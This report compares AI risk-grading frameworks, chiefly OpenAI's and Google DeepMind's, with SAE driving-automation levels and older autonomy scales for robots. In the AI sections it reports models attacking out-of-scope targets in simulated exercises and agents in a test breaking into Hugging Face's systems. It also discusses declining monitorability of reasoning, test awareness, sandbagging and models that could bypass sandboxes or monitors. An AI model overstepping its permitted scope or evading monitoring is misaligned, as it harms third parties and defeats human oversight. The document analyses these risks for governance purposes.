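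Exact requirements make failures easier to detect. Anthropic reported in 2024 that, under version 1.0, it had completed one round of evaluations three days late, and that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the policy's sixfold safety margin. Showing that a company had missed a requirement to make "a strong argument" would be much harder. Version 3 partly compensates with the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals that are not binding but can be checked. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed one of these goals, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, in October 2026, almost three months early.

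Anthropic can also still stop without a rule that forces it to, as it made explicit in version 3.1. On 30 November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The delay was to last six weeks, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Under the 2023 policy, going ahead would have depended on a list of safeguards that outsiders could read in advance.

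## OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds by risk area

OpenAI has graded its models by risk area from the start. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came out three months after Anthropic's first levels and covered four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In each area, OpenAI could grade a model Low, Medium, High or Critical.

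### The 2023 scorecard

Each risk area had two grades, one for the model without safeguards and one for the model with them. In the framework's sample scorecard, autonomy falls from Medium to Low once OpenAI adds safeguards. Unlike Anthropic's levels at the time, the two grades separated how dangerous a model was from how well it was safeguarded.

OpenAI based its decisions about a model on the risk area with the highest grade, because abilities in different areas do not necessarily improve at the same rate. It could deploy the model only if every area was at Medium or below after safeguards, and could continue developing it only if every area was at High or below. If any area was graded High before safeguards, OpenAI also had to protect the model better against theft.

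The sample scorecard has no row for an overall grade, but because one High area blocks deployment, the highest grade is in effect the overall grade. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a news summary of the framework, described it that way. The grades in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) fit this rule. OpenAI graded GPT-4o, which handles speech as well as text, Low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, Medium for persuasion, and Medium overall.

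GPT-4o's text only just reached Medium for persuasion, and its voice was Low. In tests on political topics, the text was no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, though it did better in three of twelve comparisons. The overall grade did not show any of this, and a model at Medium in all four areas would have received the same grade. The missing detail did not affect OpenAI's decision, because the framework allowed it to deploy either model. But anyone who wanted to know how close its models were to High in cybersecurity needed the separate grades.

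The areas themselves combined different abilities. OpenAI said it had grouped some risks to operate efficiently and keep the list short. The persuasion area included tests for deception. A model was Critical for autonomy if it could survive and replicate on its own, copy itself out of OpenAI's systems, or do AI research without people. The highest-grade rule therefore applied within some areas as well as across them.

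### Two grades instead of four

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the first version in April 2025, has only the grades High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It needs safeguards before deployment. A Critical model could create a new kind of threat without precedent, and it needs safeguards during development as well. In shortened form, the thresholds are:

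| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
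| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Is a superhuman AI researcher, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium grades because they had played no part in its decisions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that they had helped people think about how dangerous different models were, on a scale from 0.0 for no danger to 4.0 for Critical. The complaint is sound, because without the lower grades a model that has just become noticeably more dangerous gets the same label, "below High", as one that poses no danger at all. The decimals, however, assume equal steps between grades, which the framework did not specify.

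OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. It now tracks an area only if its risks are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and it decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It handles persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse instead. Mowshowitz was unconvinced and pointed to the old Critical threshold, which described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI's argument works well for models like GPT-4o, whose writing was roughly as persuasive as a professional's. The argument is much weaker for a model at the old Critical threshold, and the framework no longer has a grade that would show a model approaching that threshold.

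OpenAI also split up the old autonomy area. Self-improvement became a tracked area, while the ability to work for long periods without direction and the ability to survive and replicate became "research categories", which OpenAI studies but does not grade as High or Critical. The other research categories are nuclear and radiological risks, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). OpenAI cannot yet measure some of these rigorously, and others matter mainly because they could weaken its safeguards. These categories can still affect what OpenAI requires. For instance, if a model is High in any tracked area, the framework suggests a separate report on safeguards against misalignment.

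OpenAI also dropped the second grade, which rated the model with safeguards. Under the 2023 rules, it would have had to bring a Critical model down two grades, to Medium, before deploying it. Now its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company's leadership decides. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, considers the new structure more sensible, but finds no stated level of assurance for the safeguards and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The 2023 grades after safeguards also depended on judgement, but they gave outsiders a definite claim to dispute.

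### The profile of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had graded Critical in any area, on 3 September 2026. The table shows the model's grades from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) alongside three properties that have no threshold, and compares it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The jailbreak figures come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

| Property | Grade | Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
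|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Up from High |
| Biological and chemical | High | Mixed test results |
| AI self-improvement | Below High | Better at debugging research experiments |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | No threshold | Better: refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity tests, against 59% |
| Alignment | No threshold | Better on most tests: 34 serious flags in 54,218 simulated tasks, against 73 |
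| Ease of monitoring its reasoning | No threshold | Substantially worse |

The grades rest on different kinds of evidence. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's experts watched Astra attack widely used software without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours, it broke into a copy of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it broke into the official version. In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

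Whether this counts as Critical depends partly on the wording. In 2023, one route to Critical required a model to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 version sets a lower bar, requiring this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems". The other route, devising new kinds of attack from a general goal, is the same in both versions. OpenAI may have changed which models qualify while keeping the grade's name, much as Anthropic did when it revised the ASL-3 Security Standard.

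Astra's biological grade of High is a precaution. It passed OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of four tests, two of which may have become too easy to be informative. On one of these, it answered 63% correctly, below the threshold of 80%, and passed only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct, which raised the score to 90%. The adjustment makes sense because a refusal can hide knowledge, but it means a safeguard affects how accurately OpenAI can measure capability. Astra passed none of the four current tests for Critical.

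Astra did better than Sol in the jailbreak and alignment results, although its cybersecurity grade indicates higher risk. In simulated workplaces, 3.4% of Astra's runs had harmful outcomes that the user had not intended, compared with 18.8% for Sol. When OpenAI gave the models its usual policy on asking for confirmation, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%. But Astra was flagged more often for searching for login credentials, for example, so even "alignment" combines separate behaviours, and a model can do better on some and worse on others.

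The decline in monitorability makes the alignment results harder to interpret. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and Astra's reasoning is less informative about misbehaviour than Sol's. OpenAI used such a monitor to count the serious flags in the table, so Astra's lower count could reflect less misbehaviour, less visible misbehaviour, or both. Astra's count was 34 and Sol's was 73, so Astra could have misbehaved as often as Sol only if the monitor was less than half as likely to catch it. The workplace tests are somewhat reassuring because they recorded outcomes.

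Astra was also more likely to mention that it might be in a test. Apollo Research, which tested it for deception, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were therefore not substantial evidence either way. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran simulated cybersecurity exercises in which Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. The count fell to 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. The institute could not tell how much Astra's suspicion that the exercise was simulated had affected its behaviour.

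Astra and Sol are therefore incomparable in the sense defined earlier. The Critical grade triggered the extra precautions, but OpenAI relied heavily on ungraded properties when it decided to release Astra. OpenAI wrote that its alignment results made it confident in deploying the model despite the decline in monitorability. It also promised not to let monitorability decline further beyond a limit without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. Publishing that limit would in effect set a threshold for monitorability.

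### What the framework did not cover

OpenAI had acknowledged before the release that it needed more than its tracked areas. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It gave two reasons: early evidence that Astra might be Critical, and an incident in which AI agents running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

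The incident is the more telling of the two because the harm came from what the models tended to do and how well OpenAI had contained them, and OpenAI had no threshold for either. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) confirms that earlier models were High at most. Looking back, OpenAI believed that its safeguards for released products would have prevented the break-in. The 2025 framework did require safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of a model graded High for cybersecurity, but its general requirement for safeguards during development applied only to Critical models.

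OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also began monitoring all such training and testing that involved tools for models at least as capable as Sol. It estimated that the monitoring required about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting the framework. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached Critical, but it graded Astra in September under the 2025 definitions.

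Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic similarly replaced fixed controls with arguments about risk. An argument can cover alignment, monitoring and containment together, which separate capability grades cannot, but readers have to evaluate it instead of looking up a grade.

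### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind builds its Frontier Safety Framework around Critical Capability Levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without measures to reduce it. Each level belongs to one risk area, and the framework has no overall grade. A model that reaches a level undergoes a safety case review before external launch.

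In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation. It applies to models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. The two companies disagreed about whether to grade much the same ability, so grading properties separately still leaves open which properties to grade.

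In April 2026, a year after OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium levels, DeepMind added lower levels in some areas, called Tracked Capability Levels, to identify less extreme risks sooner. These provide some of the early warning that Mowshowitz found lacking in OpenAI's framework.

DeepMind's treatment of misalignment is harder to defend as a complete solution. The previous framework had experimental levels for instrumental reasoning, meant to give warning when a model began to think deceptively. The 2025 update instead addresses misalignment largely through the levels for AI research, and extends safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the advanced levels. Flynn and colleagues reason that such models could act without direction and would probably become part of how AI is developed and deployed. In that setting, the risks from misalignment and AI research interact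 strongly, so it makes sense to assess them together.

But a model can be dangerous if misaligned without being very good at AI research. Astra is Critical for cybersecurity but below High for self-improvement, and OpenAI treats unauthorised attacks by the model itself as one of its two main risks. A trigger based only on AI research could miss such a model. OpenAI's framework avoids this gap by attaching safeguards against misalignment to its cybersecurity grade.

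### Interactions and uneven steps

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its risk areas were likely to interact. Its 2025 framework explicitly covers one such interaction. A model that can hack well and work for long periods without direction might bypass its sandbox or monitoring, which would make OpenAI less able to track every other risk. With other combinations, a large change can occur without crossing any of the separate thresholds.

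Suppose an attack requires a model to deceive an employee and then exploit a flaw in the company's software. If each step succeeds 20% of the time, and the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 4% of the time. If the model improves to 40% on each step, the attack succeeds 16% of the time, four times the original rate. This could happen without either ability crossing its threshold. OpenAI could add a rule for this pair, but someone would have to think of it first, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of areas.

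The grades within an area are also ordinal. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, and Sol had the same grade in August. OpenAI strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with each launch in between, but the grade was too coarse to show why they kept changing.

OpenAI's High level also doesn't represent the same amount of danger in every area. High for self-improvement requires only security controls, while High for biology also requires safeguards against misuse. Thresholds from different companies are even harder to compare. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes progress at five times the 2024 rate, whereas Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes progress at twice the normal rate. A model could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold and still be well short of OpenAI's.

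### Thresholds based on expected harm

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a more direct approach in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold defines how much risk is too much, rather than describing a dangerous ability. One such threshold might be that a model must not raise the probability of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a certain number of percentage points. In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened experts to work towards common risk tiers for advanced AI. These tiers could also be defined by likelihood and severity.

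OpenAI's framework already contains half of such a threshold. It defines how severe a harm must be to count, but its phrase "sufficiently minimize" does not specify how unlikely the harm must become.

An assessor who knew both the probability and the size of each harm could compare risks in different areas. Suppose that releasing a model raises the annual probability of a $200 billion cyberattack by 1 in 2,000, which adds $100 million a year in expected damage. Suppose it also raises the annual probability of an outbreak that kills a million people by 1 in 100,000, which adds ten expected deaths a year. If the assessor values preventing a death at $10 million, the two risks are equal and total $200 million a year, a sum that can't be calculated from grades of High and Critical.

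The calculation would also include properties that have no capability threshold. Better resistance to jailbreaks lowers the chance that an attacker gets useful help, and better alignment lowers the chance that the model attempts an attack on its own. Worse monitoring raises the chance that an attempt succeeds before anyone stops it. An assessor could in principle estimate whether Astra's improvements outweighed its greater hacking ability and the loss of monitorability. The estimate would also account for interactions between properties, as long as the assessor estimated the probability of whole scenarios and did not count any of them twice.

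However, the result is unreliable if the probabilities are inaccurate. If the figure for the outbreak could be ten times too high or too low, the expected harm is anywhere from $10 million to $1 billion a year. A limit of $300 million falls within that range, so it couldn't settle whether to release the model. Researchers have few past cases from which to estimate such probabilities, and tests of a model's abilities are only indirect evidence of actual harm. For three of its four current tests for Critical biological capability, OpenAI wrote that even setting an indicative score was difficult, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Turning those scores into a probability of catastrophe would require many more assumptions, and a company that wanted to release a model could choose assumptions that make the probability low.

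Placing a value on a life is also a moral judgement, as is treating a small chance of an enormous disaster like a larger chance of a smaller one. A risk threshold has the advantage of making these judgements visible, but setting one doesn't give a company special authority to make them. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ultimately set the limits.

Koessler and colleagues accept that risk is harder to estimate reliably than capability. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and for now base most decisions on the capability thresholds. This would give OpenAI a reason for placing High and Critical where it does in each area, and a way to notice when two areas with the same grade carry very different risks. It would not produce a trustworthy estimate of total risk for a model like Astra.

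## The six levels of driving automation

AI developers use levels and thresholds to decide which precautions a model needs. The best-known levels for cars did not specify precautions. SAE International, an association of engineers, introduced them in 2014 in J3016 to give engineers, lawyers and regulators common terms for how a person and a car divide the work of driving. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), is a joint text with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). DIN, the German standards institute, lists a revision as a committee draft on its project page, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, and dates the start of work to August 2023.

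### How the questions produce the levels

J3016 assigns a level by asking five questions about a driving feature. Does it control either steering or speed? Does it control both at once? Does it also watch the road and respond to what happens there? If something fails, does it deal with the failure without a person? And does it work only under limited conditions? The answers give six levels:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over after a failure | Operating conditions |
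|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: conditional | System | System | Person, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4: high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

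The biggest change for the person in the driver's seat comes between levels 2 and 3. At level 2 she has to watch the road constantly and may have to take over without warning. At level 3 she can look away, but has to take over when the car alerts her. At level 4 she is a passenger, because the car must be able to reach a safe state, for example by pulling onto the shoulder, even if she is asleep.

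A level applies to a feature, not to the whole car. The same car could have level 1 cruise control, a level 2 system for highways, a level 3 system for traffic jams and a level 4 system for parking.

The boundary between levels 3 and 4 can depend on details a passenger would not notice. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, describes a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. The car is level 3 if someone in a control room steers it around the obstacle with a joystick, and level 4 if that person sends instructions and the car steers itself.

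### Whether a higher level is better

SAE states that the levels "do not specify or imply hierarchy in terms of relative merit". They also don't indicate how sophisticated the technology is or which level should reach the market first. SAE calls the levels nominal, not ordinal, and rules out fractional levels such as 2.5.

The disclaimer about merit is right, but the levels are more than "nominal". The numbers on a nominal scale are only labels, so swapping them loses no information. Swapping levels 2 and 4 would lose the fact that a level 4 feature performs every task a level 2 feature performs, plus two more. The first four questions work as a cumulative checklist, so the levels are ordered by how much of the driving the system takes over.

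SAE describes the division of work as "orthogonal" to the conditions in which a feature works, but for simplicity it "collapses these two axes into a single set of levels". The conditions affect the level only at the top, where they separate level 5 from level 4. For example, cruise control that works only at high speeds and cruise control that works at all speeds are both level 1. If J3016 distinguished limited from unlimited conditions at every division of work above level 0, it would have nine categories instead of six.

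A system at a higher level can be easier to engineer, so the level is not a grade for technical capability. Driverless airport shuttles have run at level 4 for decades, on fixed courses with barriers to keep everything else out. SAE compares them with a level 3 system that drives on open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather, which needs much more capable technology.

SAE therefore asks for both the level of any feature from level 1 to level 4 and its *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that its makers designed it for. SAE calls this pair a usage specification. It is a short profile, but in everyday use people usually give only the level.

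### What a level leaves out

A level does not indicate how fast a car can go, where it can drive, how often it crashes or how well it handles a difficult junction. It also does not show how rigorously engineers developed the safety-critical parts, which the car industry grades separately with automotive safety integrity levels.

The manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to what it designed the feature to do, because SAE considers it impossible to specify a set of tests that would conclusively verify the level. Poor performance does not automatically change the level. A level 5 car that meets a road it cannot handle is still level 5, and a person who falls asleep in a level 3 car still officially has the role of being ready to take over.

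Two features on the same level can therefore differ greatly. Wendling mentions a level 3 car that can often pull over by itself after a failure, but not on a bridge with no shoulder. Because it cannot guarantee a safe stop, it shares a level with cars that can never stop safely without help.

The same car can have different safety records in different places. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared human drivers with the driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. These percentages also depend on how people drive in each city, so Waymo's cars may not crash most often in San Francisco.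 But the differences show that you can't tell from "level 4" how much safer than local drivers a car will be.

### Three systems without a common order

Suppose a buyer is comparing three systems. The first steers and controls speed on most roads, but the driver has to supervise it. The second drives itself on certain motorways and prompts the driver to take over when it needs help. The third is a robotaxi that carries passengers in certain cities and never needs them to drive.

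| | Supervised system | Motorway system | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Where it works | Most roads | Certain motorways | Streets of certain cities |
| Must someone in the car watch the road? | Yes | No | No |
| Must someone in the car be ready to drive? | Yes, at any moment | Yes, when the car asks | No |

The supervised system works in more places than either of the others but does less of the driving, so it is incomparable with both. The robotaxi does more of the driving than the motorway system but cannot use the motorways, so those two are also incomparable.

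The motorway system and the robotaxi also show that breadth of use can be hard to compare. One set of operating conditions is clearly broader than another only if it includes all of the other's conditions, and neither motorways nor city streets include the other. An assessor could rank them by miles of road or number of journeys, but the two measures might disagree, and choosing between them requires a judgement about what matters.

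The best choice depends on the user. A commuter might travel 5 miles on country roads, 20 miles on a motorway and 5 miles on city streets. The supervised system would help her for all 30 miles, but she could never look away. The motorway system would let her read for 20 miles, but she would have to drive the other 10. The robotaxi would cover only the last 5, though she could sleep through them. If she could not drive at all, only the robotaxi would be of any use to her.

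### Waymo's freeway ban

In November 2026, Waymo's operating conditions changed suddenly while its level stayed the same. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) had classed its cars as level 4 in August. At that time, the cars used freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

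On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101, and a separate incident on Highway 280 had involved highway patrol vehicles. The department called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard because they had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps after similar incidents in May, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). In June, Waymo had also recalled nearly 3,900 cars over software that could let them enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving (Claims Journal, 2026).

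The order applied only to California, but Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. It was the second such halt of the year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Service on city streets continued. The cars remained at level 4 because they still drove without anyone ready to take over. A passenger who wanted to reach an airport by freeway could not have told from the level that these rides had stopped.

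The department treated operating conditions separately from the automation level. It added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit and left the rest of the service unchanged. If it could have acted only on the level, it would have had to either stop the whole service or let the cars keep entering construction zones.

Waymo's overall safety record was good throughout this period. In September, the company reported that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a difference of 841 crashes (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That works out to about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, against about 1,026 for human drivers. Waymo's count covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 and includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human figure is the number expected if people drove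 the same distance in the same areas and crashed at the average rate.

Waymo calculated this figure itself, but the independent IIHS study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found that its cars crash less, with 68% fewer crashes per mile in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. According to Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026), single-vehicle crashes were 85% less frequent per mile, and Waymo's crashes were generally less serious. As that headline suggests, the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

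The safety record and the ban are compatible because a system can have a low average crash rate over hundreds of millions of miles and still have a specific fault that endangers road workers, especially if that fault seldom leads to a crash. Performance therefore also needs more than one grade.

### Criticisms of the levels

Stayton and Stilgoe argued in 2020 that the levels present automation as a single progression in which machines replace people, and imply that more automation is better. They also objected that the levels leave out the roads, infrastructure and settings on which automation depends. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reviews these and other criticisms and concludes that people still read the levels as a ranking despite SAE's disclaimer. For example, some suppliers advertise "Level 2+", which suggests a product close to level 3 even though the driver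 still has to supervise it.

There is less evidence that the numbers mislead drivers. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, before the first level 3 car reached the European market. But product names may have contributed more to this belief than the levels did. In another study they cite, four out of ten cars had level 2 features with "pilot" in the name. The owners' manuals that Kim and colleagues examined did not use the SAE levels.

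Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, makes the more practical objection that some American states have turned a descriptive term into a legal threshold. Their laws on autonomous vehicles apply roughly from level 3 upwards. Since the manufacturer's intent determines the level, a company can stay below the threshold by declaring that its customers must supervise the car, however much of the driving the car does. Koopman has proposed classifying vehicles by what the person has to do, with a separate category for testing. Under J3016, a prototype that needs a trained supervisor counts as level 4 if its maker intends the finished product to be level 4.

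Wendling replies to critics that J3016 is a convention for engineers, which could have been different but is comprehensive and consistent, and that "we couldn't even be having these arguments without this framework". *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) similarly defends it as a common terminology that developed along with the technology and later focused more on people's roles.

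This is a good defence of the sharp boundaries, because a driver needs to know whether she has to watch the road and could not tell from "level 2.5". It is a weaker response to the criticism that the public misreads the levels. Wendling says that the standard is "not really aimed at the general public", but the 2021 edition's guiding principles include usefulness in law, media and public discourse.

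### Describing conditions and responsibility separately

One alternative is to describe the operating conditions in more detail. The standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) organises them into a hierarchy with three main branches. Scenery covers the type of road, junctions and temporary structures such as roadworks. Environmental conditions include weather, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements include other traffic and the vehicle's own speed. A developer can specify which conditions the system is and is not designed for, and a tester can then choose scenarios to match.

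Such a description could have shown that Waymo's cars used freeways in Phoenix but not in some other cities. Like a level, though, it records what the developer intends, so it could not have shown whether the cars would recognise a closed lane. Evidence of performance has to come from elsewhere. A separate ISO working draft, *Road vehicles — Retrospective safety performance assessment for Automated Driving Systems*, covers how to assess the safety record of systems already on the road.

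The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 starts from legal responsibility instead of SAE levels. To count as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A level 2 system fails this test no matter how many roads it works on. For each feature that passes, the authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances it may operate, and whether it needs a *user-in-charge*, a person in the vehicle who is in a position to take control.

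Whether a feature needs a user-in-charge determines who is responsible. A user-in-charge is generally not liable for how the car drives itself, but has to take over when the car signals and remains responsible for things like insurance. If a feature needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey. These categories do not match levels 3 and 4 exactly. A robotaxi needs no user-in-charge, but a level 4 motorway system in an ordinary car probably does, because someone has to drive after the exit. A car that relies on a remote driver for emergencies is level 3 under J3016, yet nobody inside it would be a user-in-charge.

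The Act also treats safety as a separate requirement. Its principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a stricter comparison than the average driver in Waymo's figures. An authorisation is in effect a profile with entries for responsibility, operating conditions and safety, each with its own legal consequences.

There is little evidence that these alternatives work better. The British government said in 2025 that it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so there are no results to compare with those of countries that use SAE levels. Kim and colleagues recommend separating a system's capabilities and operating conditions from the person's role, with a few simple driving modes for the public. Their main evidence is a three-hour workshop with seven experts in Europe. The participants reported that policymakers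 and manufacturers already switch from levels to specific features when they write rules or design cars, which suggests that levels are too coarse for those jobs. The workshop does not show that a new classification would reduce crashes or misuse.

Renaming the levels has not worked especially well either. Kim and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Seppelt and others that looked for clearer terms. People understood "assistive driving" better than "driver assistance", but the researchers found no best name for levels 2, 3 or 4, where misunderstanding who should be watching the road is most dangerous.

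## Autonomy levels for military robots and AI agents

Engineers were numbering the ways in which a person and a machine can share work long before SAE did so for cars. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators control remote vehicles underwater, especially the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. They distinguished ten levels of automation, which later researchers usually give in roughly this form:

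| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if she asks |
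| 9 | Acts, and determines for itself whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person |

The person has less influence at each higher level, but the levels measure that influence in different ways. Levels 2 to 4 concern how many options she sees, levels 5 and 6 concern her permission, and levels 7 to 9 concern what she learns afterwards. A system that allows ten seconds for a veto and then acts without reporting back could be level 6 or level 8.

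### Separate levels for four functions

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later split the scale into separate levels for four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each level ranges from fully manual to fully automatic. A designer choosing these levels should first consider the effects on people, including their workload, grasp of the situation, tendency to trust the machine too much, and loss of skills.

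Suppose a navy is choosing between two robots that clear mines from the seabed.

| Function | Search robot | Demolition robot |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: surveys the seabed by itself | Low: the operator steers its camera |
| Analysing it | High: marks objects that look like mines | Low: the operator studies the pictures |
| Deciding | Low: the operator chooses what to destroy | High: once the operator has identified a mine, the robot chooses when and how to destroy it |
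| Acting | High: places the charge | High: places the charge |

Neither robot's profile is higher on every property. The ten-level scale mainly describes decisions and actions, so it would rank the demolition robot higher, even though the search robot does more of the work before the decision.

The robots also fail in different ways. The search robot's operator makes every decision to destroy something, but she may never see a mine that the software missed, so she needs a way to check stretches of seabed where the software marked nothing. The demolition robot's operator sees the full camera feed, but the robot might set off a charge while a diver is nearby, so she needs a veto over detonations.

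### Mission, environment and independence

The four functions do not show how hard the robot's job is. A working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology addressed this in the 2000s with a framework called Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). Its three axes are the complexity of the mission, the difficulty of the environment, and the robot's independence from people.

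A robot that patrols a fenced car park all night without an operator would rank far above a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot on a scale of independence alone. But the patrol robot has a simple mission in an easy environment, while the bomb-disposal robot works in a much harder one, climbing through rubble.

Independence also depends on the other two axes. In heavy snow, the patrol robot might need help every few minutes. A grade for independence is therefore informative only with a description of the mission and the environment, much as an SAE level needs an operational design domain. The ALFUS working group still wanted a simpler summary scale that would reduce the detailed scores to a single level, up to 10.

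### The advice to abandon levels

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the Pentagon stop using levels of autonomy. Its task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of such levels and had seen the armed services spend significant time and money on competing definitions. When the chairs presented the findings in *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (Murphy and Shields, 2012), their advice was "Abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy".

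One reason was that a vehicle can be on several levels at once, because people may control some of its functions while the computer handles the rest. A drone might hold its course automatically while one person aims its camera and another decides whether to fire. The division of work may also change during a mission, such as when the drone lands.

The task force also thought that levels drew attention to the computer and away from its cooperation with people. A programme that aims for "level 6" will build the functions that define that level, but may neglect the displays that let an operator check whether the machine is pursuing the right goal. The task force blamed this approach for brittle designs, which need extra staff when something unexpected happens and are hard to adapt to new missions.

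Its third concern was that a scale ending in full autonomy encourages commanders to fear machines beyond anyone's control. The task force replied that people supervise all such systems to some degree, so none is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is.

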